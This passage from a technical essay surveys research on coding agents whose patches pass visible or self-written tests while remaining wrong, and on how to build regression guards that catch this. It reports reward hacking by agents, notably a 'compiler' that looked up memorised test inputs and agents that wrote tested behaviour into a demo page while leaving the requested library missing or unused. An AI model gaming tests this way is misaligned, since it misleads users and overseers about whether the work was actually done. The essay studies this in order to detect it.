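Lean itself doesn't seem to improve detection. The researchers built a version that writes the specification in Python and runs the tests against it. With access to both the original and the altered test, the Python version found 74.8% of the conflicts and SpecGuard found 73.9%. Lean does add a proof that anyone can recheck without trusting the model.

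The researchers also collected 22 real conflicts from GitHub projects in 2026 by searching for reports of wrong tests and checking each one by hand. SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol judged nine of them to be conflicts, eight with certificates. It called one case free of conflict and twelve inconclusive. Because all 22 conflicts were genuine, the trial could not measure false alarms. People had also already noticed all of them without the tool.

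### What the certificate leaves open

Lean can check that the conclusion follows from the formal texts, but not whether those texts match the English description and the Python tests. If a model misread C1 and wrote a formal specification that rounds down, the correct test `pages(11, 5) == 3` would receive a certificate of conflict with a valid proof.

A formal specification can also be more definite than its source. SpecGuard's version is a program that gives one result for each input it covers, but C1 and C2 don't define the result for negative totals. If the program raised an error for a negative total, a test that expects 0 would receive a certificate even though the original specification allows 0.

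This may have happened in the experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol certified conflicts for 32.0% of the altered tests whose behaviour the issue never specifies. These make up about 16 of the roughly 178 certificates in an average run. The scoring counts them as successes because it treats every altered test as a conflict. Biyani and Dvijotham say the proper verdict for such tests is "inconclusive", so the 51.1% is probably a little high.

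A person with Lean experience audited 60 certificates from correct verdicts, 15 for each model, and rated 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. All 30 from the two Claude models were faithful, compared with 12 of 15 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 of 15 for Kimi K3. In one case, from the plotting library Matplotlib, the altered test expected an error where the issue called for none. The verdict was right, but the connector returned "fails" without using the expected result, so the proof would have succeeded whatever the test required.

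The connector also caused 69% of the 99 wrong verdicts that the researchers examined on conflicted tasks. The formal specification caused 20%, and Lean's proof checking caused none. A reviewer who receives a certificate should therefore compare the three formal texts with the issue and the test. This takes a minute for the date format, but another Django task needed a specification of 192 lines.

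### A wrong test that damaged a correct program

Tests that a model writes for itself can also contradict the description, and a repair loop may act on them. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, measured how often this does harm in function-level code generation. In their system, SecGent, a model writes one functional test and one security test from the task description before any code exists, and these tests stay fixed. If the code fails, the model proposes a repair, which SecGent keeps only if the new code passes a test that the old code failed and fails none that the old code passed. Al Mamun and Uddin then evaluate the result with a benchmark's own tests, which SecGent never sees.

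SecGent kept 291 repairs across five models. By the benchmark's tests, 71 of them turned a faulty program into one that was both functional and secure, and 11 made a functional and secure program faulty, so the generated tests helped more than they hurt. Three of the 11 came from wrong expected results in functional tests, and five from security tests that rewarded unsafe behaviour.

In one of the 11, the task was to return the output of `ls -l`, which lists a directory's contents. The model Gemma 4's first program did this and passed the benchmark's tests. The generated test put a file in a directory and required the output to include the file's name and the directory's own name, but `ls -l` doesn't print the directory's name. The model had no way to report the test as wrong. It changed the function to add an invented line with the directory's name, and SecGent kept the change because both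 generated tests now passed. The new program failed the benchmark's functional test.

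## How often patches that pass the visible tests are wrong

Gemma 4's invented line passed because a generated test checked for the wrong output. A patch can also pass correct tests without fixing the bug. The audit instructions in *TestJack* list eleven patterns to look for in such patches, including hard-coded examples and changes to only one of several similar code paths.

### Ways to pass without fixing the bug

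Candidate B is a hard-coded example. Candidate C repairs only one path, so totals above two full pages still reach the old line. In real projects the paths are often separate functions, as in the Django task where Trae changed `escape` but not `urlize`. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a similar patch for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A clustering method crashed when the user gave its minimum number of samples as a fraction between 0 and 1. The patch corrected only some of the affected code, so certain fractions still caused an error.

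Incomplete fixes of this kind are common. *SWE-ABS* (2026) examined 100 agent patches that passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests but failed a strengthened suite, and classed 35 as incomplete and 47 as wrong in their logic.

A patch can also pass the tests by removing the behaviour that failed. When SymPy was set to leave expressions unevaluated, creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 raised an error saying that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. In that mode, the function that extracts the imaginary part always returned something Python treats as true, so the check for imaginary coordinates rejected real ones. The developer changed the check to test whether the imaginary part differs from zero. A repair tool called CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error and passed the tests, but SymPy would then accept a point with an imaginary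 coordinate in that mode.

Undoing an earlier change is a less obvious way to remove behaviour. A regression bug occurs when a code change breaks something that used to work. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which about half the bugs in the Linux kernel and in Google's Chromium browser were regressions. Reverting the change can often fix the bug, but it may also remove an improvement that somebody wanted.

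One of the study's 200 examples comes from jsoup, a library that parses HTML and XML. A change made the parser look up closing tags in lower case, so in case-sensitive XML the tag `</FOO>` no longer matched `<FOO>`. Restoring the old line would have fixed that case but caused a mismatch whenever a user had set the parser to lower-case its tags. The developers instead made both sides of the comparison follow the user's setting. The best repair set-up in the study, a conversation with GPT-4o that included the change that caused the bug, repaired 39 of the 200, 1.6 times as many as the best set-up without this information.

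### The evidence from older repair tools

Wu and colleagues trace the concern about overfitting to two studies from 2015. In one, Smith and others gave repair tools small student programs and one set of tests, then judged the patches with a second set that people had developed independently. Tools given a stronger suite produced patches that did better on the independent tests. Novice programmers also wrote overfitting patches, and reducing patches to the smallest possible edit did not eliminate the problem.

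Qi and others re-ran patches that earlier repair systems had produced. Some did not pass the tests that the systems were supposed to have checked, partly because of faults in the harness, the scripts that run the tests and read the results. Some harnesses checked only a weak proxy for a program's output, and in the PHP set-up the patched interpreter was used to help evaluate its own tests. Other patches did pass but still broke the program. According to Wang and colleagues, Qi's team found that most of the plausible patches amounted to a single edit that deleted functionality.

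Later counts were no better. Wang and colleagues cite a manual assessment that found 11 of 84 plausible patches for Defects4J bugs correct. Wu and colleagues cite a collection of 1,988 plausible patches, 83 of them labelled correct, from PraPR, another tool that predates repair by language models. Like Long and Rinard's ratios, these counts are weak evidence about repair by language models.

### Patches that pass a model's own tests

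An agent working on a new issue has no developer test for it and often relies on a test that a model wrote. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured how often patches that pass such a test are wrong, using 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the repair system Agentless produced one patch, and another tool, e-Otter++, wrote a test from the issue and the old code. Both used the same model, either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o. The study then ran the developer's tests on the patches that had passed the generated test.

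If a patch failed the generated test, a revision loop ran the test on the old and new code, then prompted the model to decide whether the patch or the test was wrong and rewrite that one. The loop could repeat up to 15 times. It kept a rewrite only if the new patch and test together scored higher on a measure that combined whether the test failed on the old code, whether it passed on the new code, and what share of the changed lines it ran.

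| Patches that passed | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Generated test, before revision | 229, of which 50 wrong (21.8%) | 176, of which 58 wrong (33.0%) |
| Generated test, only after revision | 22, of which 14 wrong (63.6%) | 22, of which 13 wrong (59.1%) |
| Generated test, in total | 251, of which 64 wrong (25.5%) | 198, of which 71 wrong (35.9%) |
| Developer's new tests, when revealed | 223, of which 13 wrong (5.8%) | 194, of which 22 wrong (11.3%) |

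The first row does not fit the term "overfitting", which Ahmed and colleagues use for all of these failures. Agentless wrote the patch without seeing the generated test, so it could not have fitted the patch to it. The model probably misread the issue in the same way when writing both the patch and the test, or the test was too weak to detect the error. Ahmed and colleagues did not try to separate weak patches from weak tests.

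In one Django task, a revised patch passed the generated test but failed the developer's test. The admin pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes. The revised patch called the JSON converter directly and showed the placeholder for an empty field if the converter failed. This passed the generated test, which checked one simple value. The developer's test includes a value that JSON cannot represent and requires it to be displayed as text, so the patch failed.

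The rise in Claude's rate from 21.8% to 25.5% doesn't show that revision made patches worse, because the loop ran only where the patch and the test had disagreed. Those tasks were probably harder, so a larger share of the patches that eventually passed would be wrong anyway. But revision achieved very little, with a net gain of five solved tasks. Eight Claude patches passed both the generated and the developer's tests after revision, but one of them had already passed the developer's test, and revision broke two other patches that had been right.

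The researchers tried hiding the test from the model during revision. When Claude was told only that the test had not gone from fail to pass, 14 patches passed instead of 22, and 8 of the 14 were wrong. For GPT-4o, 11 of 16 were wrong. These numbers are too small to rank the variants, but they show that a model can produce a wrong patch that passes the test when it sees only the result. A test is therefore not held out if the model still receives its results during revision, even if its content is hidden.

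The last row of the table is a best case, because the loop worked from the developer's new tests instead of generated ones. Of the patches that passed those tests, between 6% and 11%, depending on the model, failed older tests. This rate counts only damage to old behaviour. The model had already seen the new tests, so the researchers had no held-out test of the new behaviour, and a patch like Candidate B would have counted as correct. Even with the developer's tests, Claude solved only 14 more tasks.

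### Newer agents and their own tests

Both of Ahmed's models are now well behind the leading ones. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied what agents gain by continuing after their own tests pass. They used the hidden tests to score patches at intermediate points in about 6,000 runs by eight newer open models on SWE-bench Verified tasks.

Agents usually gain little by continuing to work after their tests first pass. After its first passing test run, Qwen3.6-27B issued 18 more commands, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. In the mini-SWE-agent framework, it then submitted its existing patch unchanged in 80% to 87% of these runs. Stopping the model early because tests had passed lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.3 percentage points in that framework and by 2.8 points in another, where the agent revised its patch more often. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash,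 later changes broke more patches than they repaired. Further checking by the same agent will therefore seldom fix a patch that is still wrong when the agent's tests first pass.

Evidence from feature building, which is not repair, is more discouraging. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extend a program in stages, and hidden tests check each stage. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, it passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour only 52.7% of the time. In groups of comparable runs that included both passing and failing final self-tests, the hidden pass rate was 52.9% after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one, so the self-test result carried almost no information. If the previous stage had failed, a passing self-test was right only 24.5% of the time. In these cases, the agents rarely noticed that they were building on defective code.

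### Patches that pass the benchmark's tests

Patches that pass SWE-bench's own tests can still be wrong, and Wang and colleagues tried to measure how often. They took the 877 patches that CodeStory and two other tools produced and that SWE-bench Verified counted as solutions.

Their simplest check was to run every test file in the project, not just those the developer's pull request had edited. They excluded unreliable tests and tests of coding conventions, and found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passes. One of these changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, and the existing decoder for that format could not read the result.

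They then searched for inputs on which a patch and the reference patch behave differently, using a method they named PatchDiff:

1. Run the project's tests and record which functions lead to the code that either patch changed.
2. Show a language model both patches and one of those functions, and ask for a test that passes on one patch and fails on the other.
3. Run each such test 20 times on both versions, and keep it only if it passes every time on one and fails at least once on the other.

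PatchDiff found a difference for 260 patches (29.6%), and the full developer suite had missed 215 of these. GPT-4o-mini, a small model even then, wrote the tests, so a stronger model might have found more.

A patch that differs may still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand, comparing them with the issue, the tests and the rest of the code. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 broke something unrelated to the issue, and six fixed the bug only in part. The rest made needless changes that altered behaviour or contained plain mistakes, such as catching an undefined error type.

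In one undecided case, Matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save certain figures, because one attribute, the canvas, cannot be saved. CodeStory's patch drops the canvas on saving and leaves it empty after loading, while the developer's fix keeps it accessible. The issue doesn't specify which behavior is right, so an assertion about the canvas after loading would be undetermined.

Wang and colleagues estimate from these figures that 11.0% of the 877 patches were wrong. At a rate of 22 in 77, about 74 of the 260 differing patches would be wrong. Another 23 patches failed the full developer suite although PatchDiff found no difference, which brings the total to about 97.

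This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If they were all wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from details missing from the issues, and inspecting more patches would not remove it. The tools are also old, and the estimate assumes that the remaining patches are correct because PatchDiff found nothing.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. They wrote a formal specification for each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and proved that a formal version of the developer's fix meets it. About a quarter of the model's patches that passed every hidden test violated the specification on at least one input.

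That could overstate the share of wrong patches. The specifications come from the developer's fix and tests as well as the issue, and the researchers rejected any specification that disagreed with the fixed code, so some counterexamples may show only that a patch differs from a choice the developer happened to make. However, agents given these specifications solved 95.1% of the tasks instead of 85.0%, while agents that had to write their own specifications did no better than agents with none. Some of that gain may come from requirements that the issue left out, as in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment with small functions.

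### What maintainers would merge

A project can also turn down a patch that works. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest to review 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the SWE-bench grader. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They decided whether they would merge it and, if not, chose a main reason: it did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor.

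They also reviewed 47 of the developers' original fixes, which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, roughly half of the passing patches would still not be merged, and the models' average score was 24 percentage points below their automated grader score.

The "roughly half" figure includes patches rejected for verbose code or for ignoring a project's conventions. Under the definition used here, such patches are correct unless the declared specification includes those conventions, so the figure is not the share of wrong patches. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also flagged more of its passing patches for failing to solve the problem. Many more of Claude Opus 4's patches had only quality problems. GPT-5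 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

The reviews were somewhat artificial. The maintainers could not run the project's automated checks, though they knew the patches had passed a test-based grader. The models could not revise their patches after feedback, as a person usually can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human judgements of correctness are also noisy. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Five developers assessed each patch, and all five agreed on only 118 of them.

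### Why these figures do not give one error rate

Several of these percentages are close together and could pass for repeated measurements of the same thing. The table shows what each one counts.

| Study | Patches in the sample | What counted as wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | passed a test by the same model, before revision | failing the developer's tests | 21.8% and 33.0% |
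| Wang and colleagues | passed SWE-bench's tests | failing another developer test | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | passed SWE-bench's tests and differed from the reference patch | a clear error on manual inspection | 28.6%, with 66.2% undecided |
| Ma and colleagues | passed SWE-bench's tests | violating a formal specification | about 25% |
| METR | passed SWE-bench's tests | a maintainer declining to merge | about 50%, adjusted |

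The 21.8% and 28.6% rates come from different populations of patches. Ahmed's patches had passed one generated test, while Wang's had passed the benchmark's tests, and the researchers inspected only those that PatchDiff had flagged. An average of the two rates would not describe any group of patches, which is why Wu and colleagues refuse to pool such rates.

The tools, the models and the share of patches that were correct before testing also differ. A reviewer is better off starting from the row that matches the tests the patch has passed. If it has passed only tests written by the agent's own model, the first row is the closest guide, although newer models might do better. If it has also passed the developers' tests, the full-suite result in the second row is a lower bound on the share of wrong patches in Wang's sample, because a patch that breaks existing behaviour is usually wrong however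 people read the issue.

### Visible tests when agents build whole programs

Two studies show what can happen when agents work towards visible tests for a long time, though the agents were building software from scratch rather than repairing it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test might need both in one query. The written specification requires every combination to work.

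Agents nearly always passed almost all the visible tests, but their scores on held-out tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and held-out scores was about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies. The gap tended to be smaller for stronger models and larger for bigger programs. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks where it had more than 25,000. Letting agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap.

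An agent can produce this gap by reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score is supposed to measure, or by honestly building each feature and failing to connect them. The visible score doesn't reveal the failure in either case. One agent reward hacked by submitting a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs, which is Candidate B on a large scale. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad because it includes the honest failures.

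*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) found a gap that even a perfect score on a sound test suite could not reveal. Two agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library in another web framework. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour in a demonstration page. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the suite and see each test's name and result, but not its code.

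The six runs without access to the suite produced real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. Of the 12 runs with access, 11 used it and passed 221 or 222. In seven of those 11, however, the agent wrote some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the corresponding part of the library was missing or never used.

The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the library and rerunning the tests. When they disabled column resizing in one GPT-5.5 library, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change made 12 of the 29 fail with a Claude library that the page actually used. Another GPT-5.5 run produced a single 1,758-line file with no library, yet passed 221 tests. The instructions in every run asked for reusable parts, but no test checked for them.

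## Building regression guards from the bug's behaviour

In the data-table experiment, one test that used the library outside the demonstration page would probably have exposed the agents that wrote the tested behaviour into the page. Such a test is easy to think of once somebody knows the shortcut, but people who write tests for a repair seldom know which shortcut a patch will take. They do know the bug, which makes the old code give wrong results on some set of inputs. An overfitting patch usually leaves some of those results wrong or introduces errors on nearby inputs.

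### The bug's input class

The bug's input class is the set of all inputs on which the buggy code departs from the declared specification. With R(x) again standing for the results that the specification allows for an input x,

class = {x : buggy(x) is not in R(x)}

An input that the specification does not cover is never in the class, because any result is allowed there.

For `pages`, the class consists of the pairs whose total is an exact multiple of the page size, including a `total` of zero. Of the 2,020 pairs with totals from 0 to 100 and page sizes from 1 to 20, 374 are in the class, and the visible tests check one of them. Candidate B corrects that one and leaves the other 373 wrong. Candidate C corrects 60 of the 374 but breaks 380 pairs that the buggy code got right. It is therefore wrong on 694 pairs, nearly twice as many as the original code.

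A correct patch must change the result for every input in the class and return an allowed result for every other input the specification covers. This requires two kinds of regression guard: bug-behaviour guards, which each use an input from the class to represent a group of similar inputs, and preservation guards, which use inputs the old code already handled correctly.

### From the class to a set of guards

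The construction has five steps:

1. Describe the class. If the cause of the bug is clear, derive the condition that makes the code go wrong, such as a remainder of zero. Otherwise, run the buggy code on many inputs, check the results against the specification and look for what the failing inputs share.
2. Divide the class by cause, code path and specification clause. A patch can fix one part and miss another, as Trae's patch did in Django.
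3. Take at least one input from each part. Avoid inputs that the visible tests already use, and prefer values at the edge of a range.
4. Work out the expected value from the specification. The output of the buggy code is wrong by definition, and the output of the patch is what the guard has to judge.
5. Add preservation guards just outside the class, where a patch that misjudges the boundary will do damage.

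A bug-behaviour guard belongs in the set only if it fails on the buggy code. This check is the first run of the replay that Xu and Wu used. If the guard passes, either the input is outside the class or the expected value is wrong. A preservation guard must pass on the buggy code.

The bug in `pages` has one cause, on one line, and breaks one clause, so a strict reading of step 2 gives a single part. But a `total` of zero lies at the edge of the range that C1 covers, and programmers often treat it as a special case, so it deserves a guard of its own. That gives two bug-behaviour guards, on 15 and 0 items, and a preservation guard on 7 items:

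| Guard | Buggy code | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pages(15, 5) == 3` | returns 4, fails | returns 3, passes | returns 4, fails | returns 4, fails |
| `pages(0, 5) == 0` | returns 1, fails | returns 0, passes | returns 1, fails | returns 0, passes |
| `pages(7, 5) == 2` | returns 2, passes | returns 2, passes | returns 2, passes | returns 1, fails |

The first guard rejects both wrong candidates, so the other two may look redundant. They matter for patches that nobody has proposed yet. Here are two more replacements for the last line, both of which pass the visible tests (`%` gives the remainder):

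```python
# Candidate D
if total > 0 and total % per_page == 0:
    return total // per_page
return total // per_page + 1

# Candidate E
return total // per_page + (total % per_page == 1)
```

Candidate D is right for every positive total but still returns one page for 0 items, so only the guard on 0 items rejects it. Candidate E adds a page only when exactly one item is left over. It is right for 0, 10, 11 and 15 items, and only the guard on 7 items rejects it.

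The escape rate of a set of guards is the fraction of wrong patches that pass the guards, out of those that pass the visible tests. Of the four wrong patches B, C, D and E, two pass the guard on 15 items and none pass all three guards, so the escape rates are 2 in 4 and zero. The rate depends on which wrong patches are in the pool, and these four serve to illustrate the guards. A useful estimate needs a larger pool and a way to identify wrong patches without relying on the guards.

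### One input taken from the release note

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, built such pools for repairs after a software upgrade. (This is a different group from the one that counted agents' test files.) When a project moves to a new version of a programming language or library, code that used to work may raise an error or, worse, run normally and return a different result. For example, after one change in the study, a program prints `3` instead of `Priority.HIGH`.

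The study has 73 tasks, of which 66 involve one of 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript) or the database SQLite. The other seven are controls that no change affects. In the main experiments, each repair was a choice from a menu of code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair against hidden tests and learn which ones were wrong. The expected values came from running the old program on the old version. A team can do this after an upgrade because it wants to keep the old behaviour. In an ordinary bug repair, the old program can supply expected values only for inputs outside the bug's input class.

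The weakest check ran each repair on one or more typical inputs. The stronger check added one edge input, which the researchers wrote from the release note to exercise the documented change. They accepted an edge input only if the unrepaired program failed on it, so every accepted input meets the admission rule for a bug-behaviour guard.

On the 52 affected tasks reserved for the final test, checks using only typical inputs accepted an average of 41.0% of the wrong repairs per task. Adding the edge input reduced this to 6.5%. With or without the edge input, the checks rejected 1.0% of correct repairs. On 15 changes that the researchers added after first observing the effect, the share of wrong repairs accepted fell from 47.1% to 6.1%.

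These shares count every wrong option on the menu, including many that no one would take seriously. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the menu from 405 fragments to 1,491, the share that typical inputs accepted fell from 41.0% to 27.8%, because most of the new wrong options already failed on typical inputs. The researchers accordingly warn that the shares hold only for their own menus. The escape rate leaves out the easy cases, and the counts in the paper are enough to calculate it:

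| Menu | Wrong programs that pass typical inputs | Of these, also pass the edge input | Of these, also pass a model's three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First menu | 113 | 14 (12%) | 15 (13%) |
| Larger menu | 445 | 46 (10%) | 62 (14%) |
| Larger menu with tempting wrong options | 709 | 77 (11%) | 82 (12%) |

The escape rate of the edge input is between 10% and 12% on all three menus. At 12%, the odds that a repair is correct increase by a factor of about 8 if it also passes the edge input.

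The last column shows results for inputs written by GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. The researchers used a model because they had written both the edge inputs and the hidden tests themselves, so the two might resemble each other. The model wrote up to three inputs per task from the release note and the stated requirement, without seeing the program, the menu or the hidden tests. On the first menu, 7.0% of wrong repairs passed with the model's inputs, close to the 6.5% with the researchers' own edge input. Three of the model's inputs happened to match hidden ones, and excluding them raised the share to 9.0%.

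Chen and colleagues also asked the model to mark any input for which the old output was no longer required, then tried dropping those inputs. This raised the share of wrong repairs accepted to 15.7% and did not reduce the number of correct repairs that failed. The model had tended to mark the inputs that revealed the change, as one would expect if it took a documented change in the language as permission for the program's output to change too, which the requirement did not allow. The model was least reliable at deciding what was still required.

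### Tempting wrong repairs and inputs that models write for themselves

For the third menu, Chen and colleagues added 233 fragments chosen to be hard to reject because they gave the same output as the old program on the typical inputs. In the test tasks, 297 of the resulting programs were wrong. Nearly all of these passed on the typical inputs, as intended, and 31 (10.4%) passed on the edge input. The average pass rate across tasks on the edge input was higher, at 16.8%, because all 31 were in seven tasks.

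Some of those survivors had a limit or constant that was slightly off, some applied a correct exception too broadly, and some were wrong in a part of the affected range that the edge input did not reach. A single guard misses these faults, which are of the same kind as those in D and E, and they support dividing the class before choosing inputs. Of the 297 programs, 24 passed the model's three inputs, but only 10 of those also passed the edge input. More inputs from the middle of the range would not catch the slightly wrong limits. For those, Chen and colleagues recommend values on either side of the documented limit.

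The 297 programs are a worst case, because models rarely chose them. Across four models, the fragments that made these programs wrong passed the guard 12 times when it used typical inputs and 3 times when it used the edge input.

On the first menu, the edge input also reduced how often models chose a wrong repair that was accepted. For the three models with publicly available weights, the share of attempts ending this way fell from 23.3% to 5.7% (Qwen3-8B), from 18.1% to 2.0% (gpt-oss-20b) and from 12.0% to 1.8% (qwen3.6-35b-a3b). GPT-5.6-luna had only 22 accepted wrong repairs in 456 attempts without the edge input and 7 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

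Inputs that each model wrote for itself before repairing helped less. Accepted wrong repairs fell from 98 to 80 for Qwen3-8B, from 71 to 47 for gpt-oss-20b, from 49 to 30 for qwen3.6 and from 22 to 9 for GPT-5.6-luna, out of 456 attempts each. None of these reductions was statistically significant. One reason is that weaker models often failed to produce a usable input. Qwen3-8B produced one for 30 of the 73 tasks, while GPT-5.6-luna produced one for 71.

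### When models write the whole program

Choosing from a menu is an artificial form of repair, so in a final experiment three of the models wrote complete programs, four for each of the 52 tasks. The table covers the wrong programs that ran without errors on the typical input. Its middle columns are averages over the documented changes, and its last column counts all attempts.

| Model | Wrong programs | Passed typical inputs | Also passed the edge input | Attempts ending in false acceptance |
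|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% | 12.0%, then 2.9% with the edge input |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% | 22.6%, then 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% | 8.2%, then 5.8% |

Every correct program that ran cleanly passed the edge input. For the first two models, the result resembles those of the menu experiments, although the share of wrong programs that passed the edge input was slightly above the 10% maximum that Chen and colleagues had predicted.

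For GPT-5.6-luna, about half of the wrong programs passed the edge input. The model rarely wrote a wrong program, so this figure comes from 23 programs for nine documented changes, and even the drop from 71.3% to 48.1% could be due to chance. Still, this result should worry anyone using a stronger model. A model that reads the release note well will usually handle the case the note describes, and its remaining mistakes will be on other cases. As repair models improve, guards based only on the reported example could likewise become less useful, and testers would need to cover more of the class.

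### Altering a correct patch to find missing guards

Dividing a class by hand can miss a part. Mutation testing of a correct patch offers a way to check. Take Candidate A and replace `per_page - 1` with the number it equals in the tests:

```python
return (total + 4) // per_page
```

This passes both visible tests and all three guards because they all use 5 items per page. It fails for other page sizes. With 2 items per page, it returns 5 pages for 6 items instead of 3. The guards vary `total` but not `per_page`. Adding `pages(6, 2) == 3` catches the error, and because the original buggy code returns 4 for that input, the new test is also a bug-behaviour guard.

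In *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) automated this process for SWE-bench Verified. Their tool, first named STING and later PROBE, wrote the test that exposed Trae's incomplete patch. The tool alters the reference patch in two ways. Fixed rules make single changes, such as swapping `>` for `>=` or forcing a condition to be false, and a language model, GPT-5-mini, writes versions that resemble plausible developer mistakes. The tool then removes versions that seem equivalent to the reference patch and runs the existing tests on the rest.

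In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one altered version passed every test. The language model produced such versions in 380 tasks and the fixed rules in only 50, so tests that catch simple planted faults can still miss more natural ones. More than half of these versions from each source had a changed condition.

Li and colleagues examined a sample of 77 tasks with survivors to see why the tests had missed them. In 43, the tests covered too few inputs. For example, one Django fix passes several security settings to a database program, but the test checks only one value of one setting. In 15 tasks, the tests skipped a path that the patch had also changed. In 13, the assertions were too weak. In the other 6, the tests ran in a clean environment and missed problems that appear only when, for example, a password is already set.

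Each survivor then serves as a target for a new test. GPT-5-mini receives the issue, the reference patch, the survivor and the existing tests, and has to find an input on which the survivor visibly breaks the intended behaviour. The tool keeps the new test only if it meets three criteria:

- The reference patch passes it.
- At least one survivor fails it.
- It still passes when the tool rewrites the reference patch without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. A language model also screens out tests that seem tied to the developer's way of writing the fix.

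The last criterion removed 23% of the candidates and left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. When Li and colleagues regraded the ten leading agents with these tests, the share of tasks solved fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points, and 329 patches that had passed now failed. Two repeats of the whole process gave similar average drops.

One of the new tests shows how much the choice of input matters. In a scikit-learn task, the original test inputs gave the same result whether the code rounded a number or truncated it. The new test used values for which the results differ, and patches that used the wrong operation failed.

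It is less certain how many of the 329 patches were really wrong. Two of the researchers inspected 66 of them and judged the rejections valid, though they mention one ambiguous case. Li and colleagues also compared their tool with another, UTBoost, which rejected 129 patches, but only 14 patches were on both lists. The ten agents had about 3,850 passing patches between them, so if both tools had rejected patches at random, about 11 would have been on both lists. The overlap therefore does little to confirm either tool's rejections, though Li and colleagues take its small size as a sign that the tools complement each other. The main evidence that the 329 patches were wrong is the inspected sample.

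The method also needs a correct patch to start from, and a new bug has none. A reviewer can instead alter the proposed patch, as in the `pages` example, to find changes the guards don't catch. The expected value for any new guard then has to come from the specification, because the proposed patch may be wrong. Even with a reference patch, a test can enforce a choice the developer happened to make and so reject other correct patches.

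### Checking that a guard can fail

A guard can also record the mistake it is meant to catch. In *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (Castle and Rubeck, 2026), each stored case contains an input, the approved output, a tempting wrong output and the rule that distinguishes the two outputs. The accompanying check must reject the wrong output. For example, an agent could correct the total in a record of working hours by adding a new entry when the rule requires it to change the existing one. A check on the total alone would pass, so a second check compares the kind of operation with the approved one.

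For `pages(15, 5) == 3`, the tempting wrong output is 4 and the rule is C1. Storing both helps maintainers see why the test exists and which tests they could remove. Castle and Rubeck keep every approved case in an archive but run only those that protect a boundary no other case covers.

They tried the method once, with GPT-5.4-mini and an invented application whose rules emerged during development. Code built by replaying the stored examples passed all eight of them and 14 of 21 withheld cases. Code that the agent rebuilt from the written rules also passed all eight, and 17 of the withheld cases. A three-case difference in a single run is weak evidence that rebuilding from the rules works better, but both versions show that code can pass every stored guard and still contain many errors.

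A guard may also check nothing. Running a bug-behaviour guard on the buggy code reveals this, because the guard should fail there. A preservation guard should pass on the buggy code, so the way to test it is to change the expected value to a wrong one. If `pages(7, 5) == 2` is edited to require 3 and the test still passes, the test is not comparing anything.

Singavarapu and Bhatt (2026), in *A Trust Ledger and an Execution Check for CPG-Based C-to-Lean 4 Autoformalization*, used both precautions in a program that translates C code into Lean without a language model. The program had turned a loop that always runs at least once into one that may not run at all. A small example returned 1 in C and 0 after translation. Fixing this changed none of the project's usual statistics, because both versions counted as successfully translated. The researchers therefore kept the faulty version beside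 the corrected one in the tests, so that they would notice if the fault returned. A script also alters an expected value and confirms that the checks then fail. Each of these examples takes about 40 lines.

### Why generated tests miss the trigger

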